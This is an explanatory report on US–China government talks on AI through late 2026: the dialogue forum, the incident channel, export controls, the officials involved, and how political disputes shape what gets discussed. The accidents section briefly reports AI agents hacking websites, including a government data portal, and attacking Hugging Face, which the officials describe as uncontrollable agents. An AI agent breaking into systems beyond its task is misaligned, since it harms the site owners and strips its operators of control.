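# US–China government talks on AI: how their agendas are set and how technical they are

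## Background: who talks to whom about AI, and why it is difficult

The governments of the United States and China have held formal talks on artificial intelligence since May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a standing forum, the US–China AI Dialogue, and a direct line for telling each other about serious AI incidents (the "incident channel"). The main items on the official agenda are warnings about incidents, human control of military decisions, and the testing of models before companies release them. Scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries also meet independently, but they have no authority to make commitments for either government.

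American and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A rule that both governments accepted would therefore cover most of the frontier, but if only one accepted it, the other country's companies would be free to carry on. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. The two governments cooperated much less on AI and started late. AI did not become a subject for a meeting of the two presidents until 2023.

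### Dialogue, negotiation and treaty

A government dialogue is a series of meetings in which officials exchange views. They do not have to make concessions or agree on a common text, and each government publishes its own account afterwards, called a readout. In a negotiation, officials bargain over terms that both governments will have to carry out, and they usually trade concessions. A negotiation can produce a treaty, which is a written agreement that binds states under international law.

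Treaties can be very technical. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, members may fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standardized sensors over one another's territory, and the country being observed may inspect the aircraft before the flight. But even a detailed treaty lasts only as long as governments want it, and the United States left Open Skies in 2020.

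*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both negotiated terms and a promise to talk among the results of the September 2026 summit. Trade negotiators had settled a reciprocal tariff reduction covering US$30 billion of goods. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding (a signed text that usually has no legal force) on crisis communication. The promise to talk is the AI Dialogue, whose purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI".

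The incident channel is harder to classify. It appears in the same list item as the dialogue, but it needs agreed terms to work. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that what matters is whether the text defines an "incident" and specifies who sits at each end. The two sides would have to negotiate those terms even if everything else stayed conversation. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

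Separate readouts also allow each government to describe the same agreement differently. The White House calls the new forum the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. According to its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two presidents agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the two governments can also describe a commitment differently, and there is then no joint text to settle the matter.

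Dialogues and negotiations both vary in their level of technical content. At the lowest level, officials only name a subject. As the level rises, they define it, set a procedure for it, exchange methods or data on it, and finally work on it jointly. Bucknall and colleagues draw a related distinction between coordination, in which governments acknowledge a shared goal and pursue it separately, and collaboration, in which they pursue it together. Their example of coordination is a ministerial statement on AI that 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models and study their risks. A dialogue can lead to coordination, collaboration or neither.

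### Three tracks

Diplomats sort meetings by whom the participants speak for. Track 1 talks, such as the Geneva meeting of May 2024, are between officials who speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are between scholars, scientists, former officials or company staff who speak only for themselves. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China, the United States and other countries agree on joint statements.

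Track 1.5 talks bring together private experts and serving officials who attend in a personal capacity, so the officials can try out ideas without committing their governments to them. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, ran one such dialogue on nuclear strategy with a Chinese partner in the 2000s and 2010s.

Officials in Track 1 talks can commit their governments, but they speak from instructions that many departments have cleared. Scientists in Track 2 talks can discuss a method in as much depth as they like, but nobody has to act on their conclusions. Although Track 2 participants have no official mandate, they can still influence their governments, which they often brief afterwards.

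### What each government fears

The most prominent fear in Washington is losing the lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. American officials and AI companies also accuse Chinese firms of closing the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

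China, in turn, fears being held back. Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports Xi's public position that the two countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guarding against each other". When American technology leaders called for slower AI development for the sake of safety, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". Because China is behind, it probably sees a call to slow down differently than the US does. Beijing also guards its own technology. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted in May 2026 that it had blocked the American company Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

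Both governments worry that third parties, such as criminals or terrorists, could use AI models to break into infrastructure or help build a biological weapon. Bessent said in May that he wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". By then the American company Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers might exploit it. Xi has also spoken of preventing "misuse and abuse". This looks like the easiest topic to agree on, though the two sides disagree about where the danger comes from. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers are using them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

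Accidents became a concrete worry in 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent listed "uncontrollable agents" among the possible leading dangers and held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

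An accident of this kind could also cross a border, and the affected government might mistake it for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026 that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times). Bessent has similarly said the dialogue is meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

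The fear of losing the lead makes the other dangers harder to deal with. To guard against misuse, accidents and misreading, each government has to tell its rival something about its models, tests or weak points that the rival may be able to exploit. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make a model more capable, that tests for dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear abilities draw on security secrets, and that a partner in a joint software project could hide a backdoor in it. They argue that the risk depends on the subject, so a government that wants to cooperate safely has to choose subjects carefully.

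### The bodies on each side

The White House makes the decisions on the American side. The president meets Xi, and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defence policy, coordinates the departments. Under Trump, the Treasury, which is the finance ministry, is also in charge of relations with China. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the lead American official for those relations. The State Department, under Marco Rubio, handles diplomacy in general, and the Commerce Department issues export controls.

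In practice these roles overlap. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule that Commerce issued in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the latest curbs. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also became national security adviser in May 2025, which may explain the difference.

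Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. The department formed it in June 2025 from the former US AI Safety Institute. Its task was to test models under voluntary agreements with their developers and to assess foreign models for security risks. It had technical staff but no power to stop a model's release.

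The central figure on the Chinese side is He Lifeng, who as a vice premier is senior to the ministries. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) describes him as China's lead person for economic and trade affairs with the United States. He is also Bessent's counterpart on AI. The Foreign Ministry speaks publicly for China about the talks and publishes lists of what the leaders have agreed. The Commerce Ministry handles trade negotiations and China's export controls, and it responds to American restrictions with protests or threats of countermeasures.

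Other parts of the Chinese government handle AI regulation and research. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public generative AI services that could sway opinion. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs national research programmes and helps make rules on research ethics, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, started work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

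None of these bodies has an exact counterpart in the other country. CAISI is a government office that has testers but no power to block a release. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a service off the Chinese market, but much of what it checks is content, including political content, which American testers have no reason to discuss. CnAISDA has the scientists but is not a ministry. An American official who wants to compare testing methods may therefore need to deal with two or three Chinese organisations, and CAISI cannot give a Chinese official a binding answer on testing.

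### Export controls

Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. In AI, the term mostly means American limits on advanced chips, the processors on which companies train and run large models. An exporter who wants to ship a controlled chip to China needs a licence from the Commerce Department. Bucknall and colleagues say the purpose is to protect an American advantage in AI by restricting China's access to the chips that advanced AI requires. In November 2026 the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia, The Straits Times reported. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, because a company can use a chip remotely without owning it. China has its own controls, above all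 on minerals. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November 2026. Beijing has since extended its suspension of some mineral restrictions until January, according to Sky News Arabia (2026).

### Timeline

Bessent and He have tended to meet shortly before the presidents do. Xinhua's *China, US hold candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges in S. Korea* (2026) reports a meeting on 13 May 2026, the day Trump's state visit to China began, and they met in New York four days before the White House summit in September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, counts the New York talks as the first session of the AI dialogue and dates the next to 27 November. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed that session as due that month. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

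- 15 November 2023: Joe Biden and Xi, Woodside, California
- 14 May 2024: government delegations, Geneva
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, Lima
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi, Busan, South Korea
- 13 May 2026: Bessent and He, South Korea
- 13–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi, Beijing
- 20 September 2026: Bessent and He, New York
- 24 September 2026: Trump and Xi, Washington
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi, Shenzhen
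- 27 November 2026: US–China AI Dialogue (unconfirmed)
- 14–15 December 2026: Trump and Xi, G20 summit, Miami (expected)

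## What the official talks have covered

According to the public record, American and Chinese officials have named several dangers of AI, promised each other one procedure, the incident channel, and said they expect to compare ways of testing models. They have published no shared definition of any danger, and no known account of their meetings describes an exchange of methods or data. This is a thin record for talks that began in May 2024, though both governments leave a good deal out of what they publish.

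### Five levels of technical content

A subject can come up at every meeting for years without the talks becoming any more technical. The level depends on what officials do with it. Take AI agents that break into computer systems on their own:

1. Officials name the subject when both governments acknowledge that such agents are a danger.
2. They define it when they agree on what counts, for instance whether an agent that gets into a government website but damages nothing has caused an incident.
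3. They agree on a procedure when they settle who contacts whom, how quickly and with what information.
4. They exchange methods or data when each tells the other how it tests for this behaviour, or what its tests found.
5. They do joint work when their specialists run a test together or build a tool that both will use.

The levels apply to subjects, so one meeting can reach different levels on different subjects. An agreement to meet again does not count as a procedure here, because it settles when officials will talk, not what anyone will do about an AI system.

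Governments do not always go through these levels in order. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. This was a one-way exchange of methods, with no joint work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it was possible because both countries clearly gained from preventing an accident and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

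Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination (parallel action towards a shared goal) from collaboration (joint action). This distinction overlaps only partly with the five levels, which describe how much technical substance there is. Naming a danger together is at most coordination, and joint work is collaboration by definition, but the levels in between can involve either. Two governments could write a very detailed test for dangerous models and then each run it alone, which would be highly technical coordination. An example of highly technical collaboration is the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet specialists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits. Their work helped advance arms control agreements.

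Bucknall and colleagues reserve the term "technical cooperation" for research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields. The US and Chinese governments are not known to have done any such work together on AI.

### Geneva, May 2024

The Geneva talks grew out of the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside six months earlier. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

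American officials told reporters in advance that the talks would not promote technical collaboration and that American controls on technology were not up for negotiation. Chinese delegates could therefore complain about export controls but could not expect to change them.

Afterwards, the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive". According to its readout, the two sides described their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry reported an in-depth and professional exchange on the risks of AI and on global governance. It said its delegates had asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

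Each government published only its own complaint. The American readout did not mention export restrictions, and the Chinese readout did not mention that the Americans had accused China of misusing AI. The two accounts together are more complete than either alone, but they still describe only officials stating positions.

On this evidence, the Geneva talks got as far as naming topics, and they may have gone somewhat further. "Approaches to risk management" could mean a general remark about safety or a modest exchange of methods, such as an explanation of how American testers examine a model and how Chinese regulators register one. Neither government published minutes, and the list of departments doesn't show which it was. The US Commerce Department, for example, housed both the AI Safety Institute of the time and the office that runs export controls.

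Bucknall and colleagues note that the two governments planned further dialogues. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025, but he and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi restarted the government talks in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who confirmed on 19 May, four days after the visit, that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments. Guo spoke of "constructive exchanges", of promoting AI development and of improving its governance, but did not mention a particular risk. At that point, only the American side had said publicly which danger it wanted to start with. Bessent said he wanted to keep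 the most capable models away from non-state actors.

The talks began on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during a round of trade consultations. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an "incident line". After that, he said, "we want to start discussing protocols" so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. His examples were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including hackers. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds the spread of biological weapons capabilities to such groups.

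Although a protocol is normally a procedure, Bessent said the purpose of these protocols was a shared list of dangers, and drawing up that list would only name the dangers. His remark also suggests that officials had not defined any dangers at the New York session, because they still wanted to start discussing which ones came first.

Xinhua's account of the same session, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), appeared on 21 September and described the trade consultations as a whole as "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 24 September the Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held a first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. In the report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), He Yadong promised close communication but gave no subjects or results.

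Four days later the ministry gave more detail. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, it said that Bessent and He had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI, and that the September consultations had also led to the agreement on the dialogue, the incident channel and the date of the next session. The presidents had already announced all of this by then.

The Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the "first" dialogue, although both governments had used the same word for Geneva. The ministry was apparently counting only talks held within the trade consultations. Yeni Şafak, by contrast, described the session planned for November as the inaugural one. The ministry's numbering suggests that the 2026 dialogue did not formally continue the 2024 one. No published statement from New York refers to anything the Geneva delegations discussed.

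The incident channel is the only item that the two governments did more than name. They agreed that there would be a procedure but did not publish what it was. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

### Washington, 23–25 September 2026

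Xi's state visit to Washington followed directly, and neither president brought a proposal for a rule. Trump wrote beforehand that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's statement at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* later reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

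The AI agreement from the visit was the one Bessent and He had already reached in New York. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought its new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both:

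| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "The two countries established" | The two sides agreed "on the establishment of" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
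| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Both passages cover the same three points in the same order, and both contain the slightly stiff sentence opening "The next exchange will occur". Two governments writing separately would be unlikely to match this closely, so officials probably agreed on an English wording, which each side then adjusted. If so, the passage is the closest thing to a joint text that the AI talks have produced, though neither government published it as one.

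The American text uses "SI" and the Chinese text "AI" because SI, or "super intelligence", is the US government's new name for AI. On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with the new name, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The difference in wording therefore does not mean that the two governments intend to discuss different things, although readers could think so because AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human.

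China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied the White House's report that the presidents had agreed on the new name. It replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This reply diplomatically declines the request without contradicting the president who made it.

"By November" and "in November" also differ less than they seem to, since both rule out December. "By November" would allow a meeting in October, and on a very strict reading would require one before November began, while "in November" rules out any earlier meeting. But the Commerce Ministry wrote on 28 September that the session would take place "before the end of November", which is surely what both sides meant.

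The remaining difference is whether the dialogue already existed. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" it, while the Chinese text says they agreed to establish it. This might matter legally if the dialogue created obligations, but it creates none. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one, and the Commerce Ministry confirmed that a first session had taken place.

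Neither passage defines an incident, mentions a specific danger or refers to testing models. Bessent had talked publicly about uncontrollable agents and non-state actors four days before the White House published its text, but the wording the two governments share mentions neither. The agreed text is therefore less technical than the American description of the talks.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

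In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI dangers and how to communicate about incidents. He went further in a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next summit, saying that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the most technical plan that either government is known to have announced for the talks.

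Trump and Xi then met for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also discussed trade, Taiwan and energy, so they can have spent only a small part of the meeting on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

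The Chinese account of the meeting between Xi and Trump has one sentence on AI, and it proposes coordination at most. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

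Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed at the meeting on keeping humans involved in military decisions, The Straits Times reported. Xi's sentence about human control is broader and does not mention the military. Trump said the same day that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The article quotes Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, who thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

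Neither the Chinese sentence nor the reported American remarks mention a comparison of testing practices. Bessent probably had in mind the officials' session later in November, since he had said only that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but he may have been too optimistic. The terms of the incident channel were also still open, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the summit that they were due to be settled in the following days. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system.

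Shenzhen also exposed a disagreement over global AI governance that the September wording had not addressed. In a speech to the Asia-Pacific summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, Veja reported. China wants the United Nations to have a central role. Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September, when he called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global AI governance, and Chinese delegates had made the same case in Geneva. Beijing therefore presents the bilateral talks as a step towards global governance that Trump rejects. The two governments can still agree to exchange views despite this difference, but a common standard for testing models would be harder, because they would need to decide whether it was meant only for themselves or for every country.

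Some observers doubt that China wants the talks to go deeper. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said that Xi's goal in the three summits of 2026 was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Kuo was speaking of the whole relationship, and his explanation seems one-sided on AI, because Trump was the one who wanted to leave that subject where it was.

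### What readouts leave out

These placements rest mostly on what governments chose to publish, and a readout with little detail does not prove that a meeting covered little. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke about Iran in his opening remarks to Xi, but Beijing's readout did not name the country. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, the readout also left out chip controls, rare earths, the trade truce and the spying scandal around the chip company Nvidia. The scandal may have been left out because nobody raised it, since Bessent said that the spying allegations had not come up. The readout alone therefore does not show whether a missing subject was discussed.

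Timing also affects how much a government publishes. When a reporter asked on 7 September about rumours of AI talks within weeks, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on the subject (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). Thirteen days later Bessent and He met in New York and agreed on a standing dialogue. The Commerce Ministry's statements of 24 and 28 September show the same caution. Both describe the New York talks, but the first omits their main result, the incident channel, which the ministry mentioned only after the presidents had announced it.

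The standard phrases officials use to describe talks don't show how technical the talks were. Chinese officials called the trade talks in South Korea in May "candid, in-depth and constructive", and used the same words for the September consultations. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that they used them again for talks on farm trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The words seem to mean that the meeting went normally.

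Remarks by individual officials, by contrast, can overstate what a meeting achieved. Bessent, who presented the understanding on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, led the American side and so had reason to make the meeting sound more productive than it was. An American description of what Xi agreed to is also weaker evidence than a Chinese one.

For the same reason, Bessent's remarks about what had not yet happened deserve more trust. In September he wanted to "start" discussing protocols, and in November he "expected" to exchange testing practices. If the delegations had already compared tests in New York, he would have had every reason to announce that as a result rather than describe it as a plan. His remarks are better evidence than any omission from a readout that the talks had little technical content, at least up to 10 November. They are not evidence about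 the Geneva talks, where the officials belonged to a different administration and neither readout set out what was left to do.

### The session planned for 27 November

The next session of the dialogue would be the clearest test of Bessent's announcement. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, Mao Ning of China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, Wallstreetcn reported. Only one report, published by UDN on 21 November, gave the exact date, and it did not name an official who had confirmed it. According to UDN, the two sides' teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics, partly in person and partly online.

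As of 6 December 2026, there is no known report that the session took place and no known readout from either government, so any outcome is also unknown.

Nine days of silence is long by recent standards. The farm talks were part of the same wider set of trade contacts, and the Commerce Ministry published a statement the day after they ended. It acknowledged the New York session on AI within four days. The silence therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the meeting was postponed than that it took place unnoticed. The farm talks are not quite a fair comparison, though, because officials may have been readier to publicise them. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls.

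Officials may also have met and left the results for the presidents to announce in Miami, much as the Commerce Ministry held back details in September. A late session is also possible, since Bessent and He have usually met just before a summit. In that case both governments would have missed the date they set in September, whether that meant "by November" or "in November".

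## How political tension changes what is discussed

Neither government is known to have cancelled AI talks because of a political dispute, although Beijing has suspended other talks for that reason. The Geneva meeting went ahead on the day Washington announced new tariffs, and Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after a new American rule on chips. Tension may still narrow what officials are willing to discuss once they meet, but this is hard to detect because the talks have had little technical content even when relations were good.

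### Linkage

Linkage means making progress on one subject conditional on another. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger used the word in 1969 for their policy of tying arms control talks with the Soviet Union to Soviet behaviour elsewhere, for instance over Vietnam. Even when no government sets such a condition, a dispute can make other talks harder because officials trust each other less.

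In trade, the two governments openly tie one issue to another. Beijing has tied larger purchases of American farm goods to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, VOA reported in November 2026. Later that month, Washington announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that they could double if trade talks collapsed, according to The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*.

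Neither government has publicly made the AI talks conditional on other issues. China's ministries threatened countermeasures when they protested against the chip rule in November, but the published reports of their statements contain no threat to leave the AI dialogue.

The two governments could easily link AI to trade, though. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the talks on both, and they held the New York session on AI within a round of trade consultations. Either man could offer a concession on one subject in return for something on the other without involving another negotiator. There is no evidence that this has happened.

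### Suspended talks

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drug control. Three months later, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks. The military channels stayed mostly closed until the two met at Woodside in November 2023. That meeting also led to the Geneva talks on AI.

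China suspended talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held one round, in November 2023. Washington has also put off meetings, as when Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 after a Chinese surveillance balloon flew over the United States.

Both times China suspended talks, it did so over Taiwan, not technology. This may be why chip restrictions have not led it to suspend the AI talks, although two cases are weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a crisis over Taiwan is more likely to disrupt the AI dialogue than another export rule.

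The 2024 suspension affected AI indirectly by closing a forum where nuclear specialists could have discussed the use of AI in their field. Biden and Xi still agreed four months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but with their specialists not meeting, there was no obvious official forum for working out what that principle required.

It is less clear why the Geneva talks had no second round. The dispute over Taiwan arms sales and the American election of November 2024 may have contributed, but neither government is known to have given a reason.

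### Subjects kept off the table

The clearest example came in September 2026, when US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the talks during Xi's visit had not covered the possible sale of a small quantity of high-end American chips, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. He called such chips "the crown jewels of American technology". The Biden administration had taken the same position before Geneva, so the exclusion has lasted through a change of president and a marked improvement in relations.

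Greer named the subject and said it was excluded, which is better evidence than a readout that doesn't mention it. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times it was not surprising that China's Shenzhen readout left out chips, since Beijing wanted to emphasise the overall direction of the relationship.

Excluding chips protects the AI talks from a dispute that could take up every session, but it also makes some safety subjects harder to discuss. For example, officials who wanted to compare the computing power their companies use to train a model would soon have to discuss which chips those companies have and how they got them.

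### Time spent on grievances

The documented case is the Geneva meeting, where the American delegates spent part of the time complaining about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese delegates spent part of it complaining about American restrictions. Nobody has published how long these complaints took.

On 14 May 2024, the day of the Geneva talks, the Biden administration announced that it would raise tariffs on Chinese electric cars to 100% and on Chinese semiconductors to 50%. Neither government's account of the talks mentions the tariffs. The delegates seem to have limited their complaints to AI, which suggests that officials can keep a wider trade dispute out of a one-day specialised meeting.

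By late 2026 there were more complaints about AI itself. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. The judge threw out the economic espionage counts, and Ding received a one-year prison sentence. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen secrets, according to AP's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

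That case concerned stolen files. Americans also accuse Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and doesn't require stealing anything from the developer's computers. This accusation may be more awkward for the talks, because testing a model also involves asking it many questions and recording the answers. An American company that suspects Chinese firms of distilling its model is unlikely to want Chinese testers to question the model at length.

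### Fear of seeming to give something away

An official may think a proposal is sensible and still avoid it because opponents at home would call it a concession. Officials rarely admit this, so most of the evidence is in the assurances they give. Before Geneva, American officials promised that the talks would not promote technical collaboration. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and he stressed in the same interview that Washington had curtailed China's remote access to chips.

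The two countries' agreement on science and technology, first signed in 1979, shows more directly how this kind of pressure can narrow cooperation without ending it. In 2023 a group of House Republicans urged the Biden administration not to renew it, arguing that it could help China's military. The administration extended it for short periods, then let it lapse in August 2024. The version the two governments signed that December covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, so it is useless for the work that AI safety specialists might have wanted to do under it.

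### Secrecy rules

Export and secrecy rules may keep experts from saying much, even when their government wants the talks to succeed. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national as an export, wherever the conversation takes place, although they exempt published research. Tests of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon draw on classified knowledge.

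China has tightened its own rules. According to a US government advisory reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), one new decree restricts transfers of technology and commercial data abroad. Another lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country. The advisory was written to warn American companies, so it stresses the harshest reading of the decrees. China's Commerce Ministry responded that the rules are defensive and that law-abiding companies have nothing to worry about, Global Times reported.

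In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Under the draft, a Chinese scientist could therefore still discuss published testing methods but would have to be more careful with unpublished ones.

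No known account of the official talks describes a delegate holding back because of such a rule. The nearest documented case is from outside the talks. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. If that advice still applies, it would affect who can attend meetings and what they can say there.

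### November 2026, day by day

November 2026 is the best available test, because the two governments were preparing their most technical session so far while several disputes grew worse.

The month's first dispute began on 6 November, when the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed. US investigators were examining whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and American intelligence officials suspected that she worked for China. Beijing denies this, and the Justice Department said on 12 November that it had not reached a conclusion, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng on the day the story appeared. Greer's account of the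 call dealt mainly with farm purchases and minerals.

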